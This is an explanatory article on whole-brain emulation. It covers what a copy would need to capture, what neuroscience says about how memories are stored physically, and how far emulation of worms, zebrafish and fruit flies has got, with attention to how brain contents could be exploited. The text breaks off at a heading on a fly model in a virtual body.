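# Whole-brain emulation: whether human minds will be copied into computers, and whether people can keep their brains from being exploited

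## What is whole-brain emulation, and what are a brain's contents?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in microscopic detail and use the scan to build a computer model that responds to the world as the original would have. A good enough copy of a person's brain would carry that person's memories, skills and character. Nobody has emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. One worry is that anyone who held an emulated mind could copy it and run it as often as they liked, as they could with any other program.

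In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) trace the idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts gradually replacing living brain cells. They credit the first careful analysis to a 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle, who thought that a complete analysis of the human brain's wiring was "only a few decades away". At about the same time, the roboticist Hans Moravec brought the idea to general readers in his book *Mind Children*. In the version in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, a robot surgeon with billions of microscopic fingers opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. It monitors the exposed layer of cells, simulates their activity, removes them and connects the simulation to the tissue underneath. It repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec was happy for readers to treat such proposals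 as thought experiments, but he considered them real and highly desirable possibilities for the foreseeable future.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the surgery scene into an engineering problem with milestones and resolution requirements. It grew out of a May 2007 workshop whose participants deliberately avoided ethics, identity and social consequences. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of progress since then, leaves out the same subjects. Neither document helps much with what someone might do to a copied brain, but both are essential for working out what that person would need to do it.

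### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically and chemically. A neuron adds up the signals that reach it, and when the total crosses a threshold it fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The spike travels along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it sets off a response in the next cell. Synapses change with experience. According to Moravec's *After Life* (1989), what an animal learns is stored in these connections between cells.

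A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses that join them. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes how neuroscientists reduce it to a matrix, a very large table in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The table leaves out a lot, including each synapse's exact strength and delay and each cell's electrical properties, so a connectome narrows down how a brain works but doesn't settle it.

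A brain's contents are the information that makes up a person's memories, skills and character, whether it is in tissue, a scan or a running emulation. Neural data is a much broader term for any recorded information about a nervous system, even the electrical readings from a headset. Most of today's neural data contains only a very small part of anyone's brain contents.

### Emulation and simulation

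Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means reproducing the low-level workings of one machine on another. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on a disputed claim from March 2026, compares a weather simulation with an emulated console game. The simulation predicts next week's temperature fairly well and then breaks down, because its approximations are coarser than the real atmosphere. The game can run correctly on a laptop indefinitely, because the emulator reproduces the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics.

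The formal version goes like this. Take a system with an internal state x, a rule f that turns the present state and the input I into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into an output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and its own rules F and G simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. A model of a brain would probably fail even the test for simulation if the test were applied strictly. Brains are very likely chaotic, so tiny differences at the start would grow until the copy no longer matched the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard that requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

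Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would most likely make one up, while an emulation would either retrieve the memory or find none.

They also set a floor, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". On the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, it comes to five conditions:

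- The model includes approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- Its wiring follows an accurate connectome at the level of synapses.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", units that add up inputs and fire but have no shape.
- It runs on the timescale of neuronal spikes, which is milliseconds.

In the written report, a model counts as "whole brain" with 90 percent of the neurons. On the website, the threshold is 95 percent of the neurons, across 95 percent of the brain's volume.

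The researchers deliberately set a low standard. A model can meet all five conditions and still predict the brain's behaviour badly, because faithfulness is measured separately. None of the conditions requires the model to learn, so a person copied to this minimal standard might be unable to form lasting new memories. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) requires more for an emulation to count as biologically faithful, including connections that grow and get pruned, interacting systems of chemical signals, neurons divided into compartments, and a virtual body.

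All these definitions depend on a chosen level of detail, and nobody yet knows which level is right. A console emulator can ignore the electric currents in the chip because only the logic affects the game. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Whole-brain emulation assumes that brains have it too, at some level coarse enough for a computer to handle. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants guessed that this level lay between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside parts of each cell. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved.

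### Uploading, and whose brain it is

Uploading means making an emulation of a particular person, usually with the aim that the person lives on in it. The word covers several achievements that Sandberg and Bostrom rank as separate levels. The lowest levels are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which is an emulation yet. The next level is a model that produces recognisable brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep. Above that are a generic emulation, which behaves and learns like a human being but not like any particular person, and then an individual emulation, which keeps most of one brain's memories and skills.

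They put three further criteria at the top, which they admit are hard to test: that the emulation can fill a human social role such as a job, that it has conscious experience, and that it is the same person as the original. Each criterion bears on exploitation differently. An emulation that can do a job is worth money whether or not it feels anything, but it can suffer only if it is conscious. The person who was scanned has selfish grounds to fear that suffering only if the emulation is a continuation of them.

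In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many organisms to get enough coverage. If he is right, the first human emulations won't contain any identifiable person's brain contents, and the danger to any particular individual will come later than the technology.

### How an emulation would be made

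The 2008 plan was to scan a brain, translate the scan into a model and run it. Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording living brains as a separate capability, because wiring alone leaves too much unknown about how a neuron behaves. They propose recording activity, mapping structure, then building and testing a model.

Researchers record neural activity in living animals by inserting electrodes that pick up spikes from hundreds or thousands of cells, or by engineering neurons to glow when active and filming them through a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the rest respond, which reveals cause and effect rather than only correlation. They use the results first to set the numbers in the model and then to check it. Brain-wave headsets and hospital scanners cannot replace these methods because they cannot detect single neurons or single spikes. In people,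 researchers can make such detailed recordings only in clinical settings and from tiny volumes of tissue.

Recording a whole large brain at that resolution will probably be impossible for a long time. The proposed alternative is to study small animals, in which researchers can measure nearly everything, to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour. Researchers would then apply those lessons to a human brain known only from its dead tissue. Schons calls this approach speculative, but it matters here because, if it works, someone could copy a person without their cooperation in life or any recording of their living brain.

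Mapping a brain's structure destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove it from the skull, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, also uses dead tissue, but swells it until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses. It also preserves molecular labels, which electron microscopes mostly miss and which help to show how a given cell or synapse functions.

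The model is a network of equations, one for each neuron. Even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers. According to Schons, the main difficulty in emulating a brain is getting the biological data needed to set these numbers correctly. Researchers then test whether the model predicts brain activity that they didn't use to fit it. They also connect it to a simulated or robotic body in an environment and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

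A brain model can easily pass the test with a body when the body supplies much of the behavior. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected an existing model of the fruit fly's brain to an existing virtual fly body, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The virtual fly walked, groomed itself and fed. But the body came with ready-made routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model did little more than choose among them. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), even a random generator plugged into such a body could produce something that looks like a fly. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, wants tests that compare a model's internal activity with a living animal's. Similarly, fluent conversation from a human copy would show only that its outputs match the person's, which is enough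 for a simulation but not for an emulation.

### The four states of brain contents

Brain contents can exist as living tissue, as dead or preserved tissue, as a stored scan, or as a running emulation. An exploiter has to get hold of something different in each case, and a safeguard that works for one may give no protection for another.

A living person's brain contents are very hard to take. Sandberg and Bostrom found the prospects poor for scanning a brain without harming it. In cats, each heartbeat shifts brain tissue by a tenth of a millimetre or more. The diffusion of water limits magnetic resonance imaging of living tissue to details of about 7.7 micrometres, while resolving the thinnest nerve fibres requires about 5 nanometres, more than a thousand times finer. They thought that only very invasive probes or advanced nanomedicine could overcome these limits. With any method now in view,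 an exploiter would need the person's body and would kill them in making the copy. Coercion, interrogation and headset recordings work on living people but yield only fragments of their brain contents.

Death removes that obstacle, but the tissue then starts to decay. Eventually it passes the point of information-theoretic death, after which no technology could recover the person's memories and character. Brain preservation, by chemical fixation, deep cooling or both, is meant to stop the decay before then. Someone who wanted to exploit a preserved brain would need physical possession of it, the equipment to slice and image it, and the knowledge to turn the images into a working model. They could take their time, since well-fixed tissue keeps. But there is only one original and scanning destroys it, so whether a preserved brain is exploited depends almost entirely on who has custody of it.

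A brain scan is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original. Size gives some protection at first, because raw images of a human brain would fill a zettabyte (a billion terabytes) or more. But the working model made from them might need only a few petabytes, several hundred thousand times less.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides emulation into two largely separate problems. Scanning captures the state of one particular brain, much as a list of weights captures a trained neural network. "Functionalization" is roughly the problem of finding the rules by which such a state produces activity, and a scan cannot be run without them. Other people can work on those rules using other brains, so a scan that nobody can run today may become runnable decades later without anyone having touched it. Its holder would not need to understand how the mind in it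 works. On Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, a complete enough database and the local rules that update it from moment to moment would be enough to run it.

Once an emulation is running, all of that work has been done. An exploiter needs either the program, a saved state and enough hardware, which for a human brain probably means a large data centre, or control of the machines on which the emulation already runs. Whoever controls the machines supplies everything the emulated person sees and hears. They can also rewind the emulation, resetting it to an earlier saved state and running it again with different inputs. Someone who can only exchange messages with the emulated person has far less power. They can lie or threaten, as people do online, but they cannot erase the memory of a failed attempt and try again.

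## What must be read from a brain to copy a person's memories?

A scan can capture a person's memories only if they have a lasting physical form and the scan is fine enough to record it. They almost certainly do have such a form. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake up with their old memories. Drugs that stop cells from making new proteins disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during training or soon afterwards, but don't affect recall if it receives them six or more days later. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), who review this evidence in *What are memories made of?*, infer that long-term memories depend on stable structures rather than on continuing activity. How fine the scan must be is much less clear, because neuroscientists don't agree on which structures matter.

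### Connections between neurons

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a memory is stored in a group of neurons whose connections strengthened because the neurons were active together. Researchers later discovered long-term potentiation, which works in roughly this way. A neuron that signals often to its neighbour starts to release more of its chemical messenger. The neighbour adds receptors and enlarges the dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which it receives the signal. Electron microscopes can resolve spines, so a connectome can include a rough measure of each synapse's strength. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) found that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses in storing memories, but conclusive evidence was still missing.

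The most striking support comes from experiments on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave. The review *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders* describes the method. Researchers engineer mice so that neurons active during learning switch on a gene for a light-sensitive channel. Days later, the researchers shine light into the brain to make those neurons fire, and a mouse that once received a shock freezes as if it remembered it. Since the first such experiment in 2012, researchers have also erased particular memories, linked separate ones and implanted artificial ones.

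These experiments identify cells that take part in a memory, but they don't show where its content is stored. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) recorded from the mouse hippocampus, a region that forms memories of events, while they stimulated tagged cells with light. They report that the network kept its own patterns of activity instead of adopting the one the light imposed. The light may work more like a cue for the memory than a recording of it. Most of the evidence also comes from unpleasant memories, as *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* points out, and freezing in fear reveals very little about what a mouse remembers.

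A team at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science taught mice to fear a place, then examined the connections from the hippocampus to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells* (2026) reports that synapses became more numerous and larger only where one engram cell met another. Blocking protein production once, just after training, prevented most of the growth in size but left much of the increase in number. Those mice showed less fear on their own but still responded when the team artificially activated their engram cells. Repeated treatment prevented both changes, and even artificial activation then produced a much weaker response.

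One reading is that the new connections hold the memory, while their strength determines whether the animal can recall it unaided. If so, an emulation built from a scan that recorded the connections accurately but their strengths poorly might contain memories that the emulated person could not recall.

But the pattern does not hold everywhere. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used electron microscopy to reconstruct a pathway within the hippocampus and found no preferential wiring between engram cells (*Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*).

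A more recent experiment casts doubt on the importance of individual synapses. Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, trained mice to fear one place and to find sugar pellets in a maze, then put them into artificial hibernation for two days. More than half of the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared, but the mice still remembered both lessons. Large spines were no more likely to survive than small ones, according to *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), a statement from WPI-IIIS, a Japanese sleep institute that took part.

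Tight clusters of synapses survived, as did terminals that each contacted several spines. The researchers kept a comparison group under long anaesthesia and gave it a drug that blocks synaptic strengthening. In that group, those arrangements broke down and the memories were lost. This suggests that the arrangements help maintain memories, but the groups also differed in other ways, and the researchers have not yet manipulated the clusters directly. Kazumasa Tanaka, one of the researchers, says in Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* (2026) that the result does not count against long-term potentiation as the way memories form, but that potentiation may not be what maintains them.

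### Molecules, neuromodulators and glia

Learning changes synapses, but it can also alter the ion channels that determine how easily a neuron fires, the chemical marks on its DNA, the insulation around nerve fibres and the mesh of proteins around cells. In the rationale for its memory prize, the Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) called the evidence for synaptic storage compelling but "nowhere near sufficient" as proof. As a possible exception, it cited Johansson and colleagues (2014), who found signs that single cells in the cerebellum can store the timing of a learned response internally.

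Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also affect memory. The Transmitter's *Learning and memory* mentions a study in which astrocytes, star-shaped glia that surround synapses, could activate or disrupt fear memories. Technology Networks' *Cutting Brain Connections Can Boost Memory* describes another experiment, in which researchers engineered astrocytes to remove about 27 percent of the excitatory synapses in one mouse memory circuit, and the remaining synapses grew stronger. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond, are another factor. At a November 2025 panel on reading memories from connectomes, recorded for the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), a panelist said of neuromodulators, "We have no idea how to deal with them right now."

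Something can affect a memory without storing it, as blood supply does. If astrocytes and neuromodulators follow the same rules in everyone, researchers can learn those rules from other brains and build them into the model. Only the details that differ between people because of their experiences must be read from the person's own brain. These clearly include synaptic connections. Whether they also include some molecular details is unsettled, and the answer greatly affects what the scan must capture. One panellist thought that it might be enough to record each synapse as large or small, but acknowledged that other laboratories' work on the hippocampus points to much finer gradations.

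Some molecular detail is becoming easier to get. Andrew Payne, who runs the non-profit E11 Bio, told the panel that his group could identify 24 proteins in the same sample it used to trace the shapes of neurons.

### What neuroscientists believe

In 2016, Poo and colleagues wrote in *What is memory?* that there was "a clear consensus" that particular assemblies of synapses store the engram. To check this, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed a 28-question survey to two groups of neuroscientists between August and October 2024, and 312 replied. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory (12.1 percent of those with working addresses), and 279 were listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference (a 7.3 percent response rate).

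Among those who answered, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular or subcellular details. But only 45.6 percent agreed that it would be possible in principle to extract a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain that included its biomolecules, and 32.1 percent disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5 percent chose measurements of changing neural activity.

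The respondents also considered an animal brain preserved by ideal aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes tissue chemically before deep cooling. Their median estimate of the chance that such a brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41 percent. The answers clustered around 75 percent and 10 percent, so the median does not represent a typical opinion.

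They gave a median probability of 40 percent to a harder task, using a preserved brain to build an emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. That question assumed that researchers had activity recordings only from other members of the species. With recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62 percent. Respondents apparently thought that recordings from the living animal would add useful information, but many still thought the emulation had a serious chance of working without them.

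The memory specialists' median estimate for decoding a preserved brain was 30 percent, against 50 percent for the conference group. The gap was not statistically significant, but only 25 specialists finished the survey, too few to rule out a real difference. Across all respondents, estimates did not correlate significantly with how much people said they knew about memory, preservation or neural modelling.

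The survey undermines the claim of a consensus on details. It shows that belief in readable brains is common among the neuroscientists who replied, but not that they are right. Nobody has read such a memory, so the respondents had no past successes to judge from, and a few called their own answers "wild speculation" or something similar. More than nine in ten of the people contacted did not respond, so enthusiasts for brain preservation may be over-represented, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory.

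The researchers also have a stake in the subject. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. In Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, Zeleznikow-Johnston predicts that the 40 percent figure will rise slowly as emulations and brain implants improve, which is a plausible guess about future opinion. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of a human emulation by about 2125.

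### Why a wiring map does not run by itself

Even a perfect connectome leaves open what the neurons will do. In a very simple model, each neuron i has a voltage v_i that changes from one millisecond to the next:

τ_i dv_i/dt = −v_i + Σ_j w_ij s_j(t) + I_i(t)

Here s_j(t) is the signal arriving from neuron j, w_ij is the strength of the synapse from j to i, and I_i(t) is input from outside the network. The neuron fires when v_i passes a threshold θ_i. The map shows which w_ij are not zero and gives some idea of their size. It does not directly show θ_i or τ_i, which sets how quickly the neuron responds. Two models with identical wiring can therefore behave very differently. If a model's thresholds are too low, activity can spread through the whole network, and if they are too high, it dies out.

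Researchers can sometimes work out the missing numbers from what a circuit does. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a model from the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits and tuned the unknown values until the model could detect motion. The model then predicted the activity of real fly neurons. This works because every fly's visual system does much the same job. A circuit that holds someone's memory of a particular school has no equivalent in other brains, so researchers could not tune a model of it this way without already knowing the memory. They would have to infer the numbers from the appearance and chemistry of the circuit's cells.

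Interpreting what a scan records is a separate difficulty. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a certain spot, but the same cell can represent different spots in different rooms. Strong synapses between two place cells don't reveal which spots they represent. Decoding a memory requires solving this problem, but emulating the brain may not. If the model's activity is right, the emulated person can interpret their own memories, as the original did. However, nobody could check those memories against the scan. Anyone checking them would have to question the emulated person and compare the answers with what they knew of the original's life.

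### Why a frozen copy could not learn

A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Lasting changes to synapses develop over hours and days, and they need a separate equation, which might look like this:

dw_ij/dt = η h(s_j, s_i, m)

The function h is a learning rule. It turns the activity of two neurons, together with chemical signals m, into a change in the strength of the synapse between them, and η sets the speed of that change. If η is zero, every synapse keeps the strength it had in the scan. A real rule would also have to create and remove synapses.

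An emulated person with frozen synapses could still talk, use old skills and recall the original's past. They could hold a new telephone number in mind while neural activity sustained it, but the model would contain no trace of it afterward. They would also never learn to recognize anyone they first met after the copying. The copy would still be worth stealing, because the original's secrets would be as accessible as ever.

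A single scan captures the results of a lifetime's learning but not the rule by which synapses change as a person learns. Researchers would have to discover that rule by watching synapses change in living animals, then test it over long periods of emulated time. Mistakes in the equation for neural activity from one millisecond to the next should quickly produce strange activity. But a learning rule that strengthened synapses slightly too readily might seem fine for a day, then overwrite the person's memories over the following months.

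The rule must also keep old memories stable while the tissue around them changes. Tanaka notes that engrams drift within days, so a memory can last longer than the strengthened connections that first formed it. Dyes that mark recently changed synapses may help, because they let one sample show the wiring at more than one time. Payne expects such methods soon, but they require labelling a living brain and would not recover this history from someone who had died without the treatment.

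### The $100,000 prize for decoding one memory

Aspirational Neuroscience, a community of neuroscientists run by Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 to anyone who can decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. The prize was still available in December 2025. The community also makes smaller awards for progress towards that goal, which went to Sebastian Seung, Srinivas Turaga and Sven Dorkenwald in 2025, according to *Institute Research Recognized at Society for Neuroscience 2025* (Institute of Neurobiology, University of Puerto Rico, 2025).

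So far, researchers have mostly found signs that an animal learned something, but not what it learned. One study, featured in the Carboncopies Foundation's journal club in October 2025, searched maps of the hippocampus for synapse sizes that learning would explain. About half of the synaptic weights in one region, CA1, fitted the expected pattern, but the study did not recover a specific memory, such as a route through a maze.

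The November 2025 panel spent much of its time discussing what "non-trivial" should mean. An audience member described a fly that learns to stop extending its feeding tube towards sugar after tasting something bitter. The circuit has about 20 known neurons, and the speaker thought researchers could find the physical basis of the change in three months. A panellist doubted that this would convince friends at a dinner table. Other participants wanted to count the bits of information recovered.

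The zebra finch is a stronger candidate, since it learns one song and keeps it for life. According to one theory, a chain of neurons fires in sequence like a timer and drives the cells that control the bird's voice. If the theory is right, researchers could trace the chain in a dead bird's brain and work out the syllables and their lengths, perhaps well enough to play the song. For mice, one speaker suggested recording ten place cells before mapping the brain. A decoder would be given one cell's preferred location and would have to predict the other nine locations from the wiring.

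Most of the panellists in The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* guessed that somebody would succeed within about five years, while the host guessed more than 30. The panellists all work on brain mapping or emulation, so their optimism is not surprising. Their experiments also rely on decades of research into well-understood circuits. A success would show that a map can hold a readable memory, but nobody could use the same method to look up an arbitrary fact in a human brain. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the decoding might rely on a wrong theory of the circuit even if the memory was in the synapses.

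### How much detail a copy needs

If neural connections and their approximate strengths are enough to copy memories, researchers can scan at lower resolution, store less data and run simpler models, so human emulation could come sooner. Memories could also be copied from a more damaged brain, since losing fine molecular detail wouldn't erase them. If the brain stores the same information in several places, software might infer some missing connections from those that remain. If memories depend on exact receptor counts or the states of ion channels, emulation will take longer, and slight damage could erase the information required to copy them.

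The number of missing synapses seems to be a poor guide to how much memory is gone. The hibernating mice lost over half of their hippocampal synapses and kept their memories, though their brains were alive and the synapses that mattered seem to have survived. An audience member at the panel cited a lecture on Alzheimer's disease that linked a loss of only 4 percent of synapses to severe memory problems. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Alzheimer's harms the brain in other ways too.

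The information in a brain structure may sometimes survive after the structure disappears. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite an experiment in which spines on hippocampal neurons vanished when the tissue was cold and reappeared in the same places when it warmed. Something in the cells must have marked those places. An ordinary wiring map of the cold tissue would have missed the spines, but researchers might have been able to reconstruct them from a scan that captured the markers.

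Someone who hopes to be emulated should therefore worry that the copy will need delicate molecular detail that preservation destroys, while someone who fears emulation can't assume that a damaged brain is unreadable, because a rough map may be enough. How fast a brain decays after death matters to both, but nobody can say when decay has made copying impossible without knowing which details hold the memories.

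## How far has emulation got in small animals and mice?

Researchers can best learn how much detail a copy needs by studying animals whose brains are small enough to map and record almost completely. They have not yet done both thoroughly in the same animal. By October 2025, according to Schons, they had mapped all the brain wiring of eleven individuals, nine worms and two fruit flies. The best recordings that could distinguish single cells covered about 80 percent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish and 50 percent in a worm, but only 1 percent in a fruit fly and 2 percent in a mouse.

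### The roundworm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons by the usual count. John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough for the job, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The map combined tissue from five animals, so it doesn't describe any single worm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age. Nobody knows how much those differences matter for a model.

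Four decades later, no one has built a faithful digital worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, linked models of ion channels, neurons and muscles to a simulated body that could crawl. Its builders had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and estimated others from related channels in other species. Signals ran from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the virtual worm could not react to its own movements.

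BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closed that loop. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The team matched five neurons to electrode recordings from real cells and set the others by functional group. They then used an optimization procedure to adjust the connections until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those recorded in living worms. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real one does, but it does little else. Real worms also sleep, learn which smells go with food, and leave a meal to look for mates. Because the team tuned the connections to reproduce the recorded activity, the match is weak evidence that the connections are right.

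A wiring map also misses some of the worm's signals. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they share no synapse with. These chemicals include more than 300 neuropeptides, and no worm model had incorporated them as of September 2025. Recordings were also incomplete. One of the largest datasets from freely moving worms covers about 150 head neurons for 16 minutes per animal, at fewer than two frames a second.

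Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the worms' biology, and could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because nothing in it corresponds to the worm's own wiring.

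Sceptics of emulation often bring up the worm. Schons summarises their case as "Still no convincing digital worm," but points out that worm modellers have had little money. The lack of a convincing emulation is strong evidence that a wiring map alone isn't enough to emulate a brain. It is weaker evidence against emulation in general, because nobody has measured how each of the worm's neurons turns its inputs into outputs. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed making these measurements, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

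### The larval zebrafish

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent for its first week or two, so researchers can film nearly its whole brain through a microscope. For a dataset called ZAPBench, Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light. They took about one frame a second, which is around a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. Another group recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at more than 200 frames a second, but presented data from only one fish.

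Several teams have imaged whole larval zebrafish brains with electron microscopes. In September 2025, people were still correcting the software's tracing of the neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues expected a wiring map of the ZAPBench fish in about a year. With that map, researchers could compare wiring and activity across most of a single vertebrate's brain.

Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of one fish's brainstem that holds its eyes steady, and built a very simple model from the map. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 other fish. Another model, simZFish, controls a swimming robot that can hold its position in moving water by sight alone. Each unit in simZFish's network stands for a whole population of neurons, so the model reproduces one behaviour rather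 than a particular fish's brain.

### The fruit fly's wiring comes to life

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the complete connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting it. That came to 19 minutes per neuron, compared with more than 11 hours in a 2018 project. Another team has since mapped a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. The two contain about 166,000 neurons in total.

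Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female map into a running model of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron follows the same two equations:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

Here v_i is the neuron's voltage and g_i is the input still acting on it. Without new input, g_i fades within a few milliseconds (τ is 5 milliseconds) and the voltage drifts back to its resting value, V_rest, over a few tens of milliseconds (T is 20 milliseconds). If the voltage climbs from −52 to −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each time neuron j fires, g_i jumps by

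w_ij = ± W × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses from j to i. The sign is positive if j excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them, which software had predicted from the microscope images. W, the effect of a single synapse, is the same everywhere and is the only number the team tuned. They chose it so that strongly activating the fly's sugar sensors would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

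The team then looked for the neurons that link tasting sugar to extending the proboscis. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the movement. The model predicted that all ten would respond and that eight could activate MN9. It was less accurate about which neurons are necessary for the movement, identifying three of the five that experiments had found.

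The model also made untested predictions. One group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, was thought to attract flies to mildly salty food. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. When the researchers used light to activate the same neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar water but still responded to strong sugar water. The model also predicted that the pathways for sugar and water share many neurons. When the team silenced the sugar sensors in real flies, fewer of them reached for plain water.

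To check that the wiring was responsible, the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in only 1 run out of 100 with shuffled ones. So the result depends on how this brain is wired, not just on its mix of strong and weak connections. But because the test shuffled all the strengths at once, it doesn't show how many errors the map could contain before the model stopped working, which someone planning to scan a human brain would need to know.

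Grooming gave a more independent check of the model, since the team had tuned W on feeding. A fly cleans its antennae when touch neurons there are active. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to a cell that helps trigger grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses strongly activated the cell, though the wiring map might suggest that both would. Recordings from real flies showed the same result. Three cells that appear to be inhibitory probably block the other group's signal, but the researchers have tested this only in the model.

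Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of their 164 testable predictions were right, but this figure slightly overstates how well the model predicts. For 106 of the predictions, they activated one cell type at a time and checked whether the proboscis moved. The model got 101 right, or 95 percent, but someone who guessed "no movement" every time would have got 92 of the 106 right. The team reports an accuracy of 84 percent without that experiment. An account quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives the model's accuracy as 95 percent, which matches the result from the easiest part of the test.

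Neurons in the model are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input has no effect. This may be why the model missed the role of a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. It also failed on a type called Usnea, which probably relies on neuropeptides. The model leaves out neuropeptides, gap junctions, hunger, learning and differences in cell shape. It works surprisingly well for two short reflexes, but its makers expect it to do badly on circuits that depend heavily on these features.

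### A fly model in a virtual body

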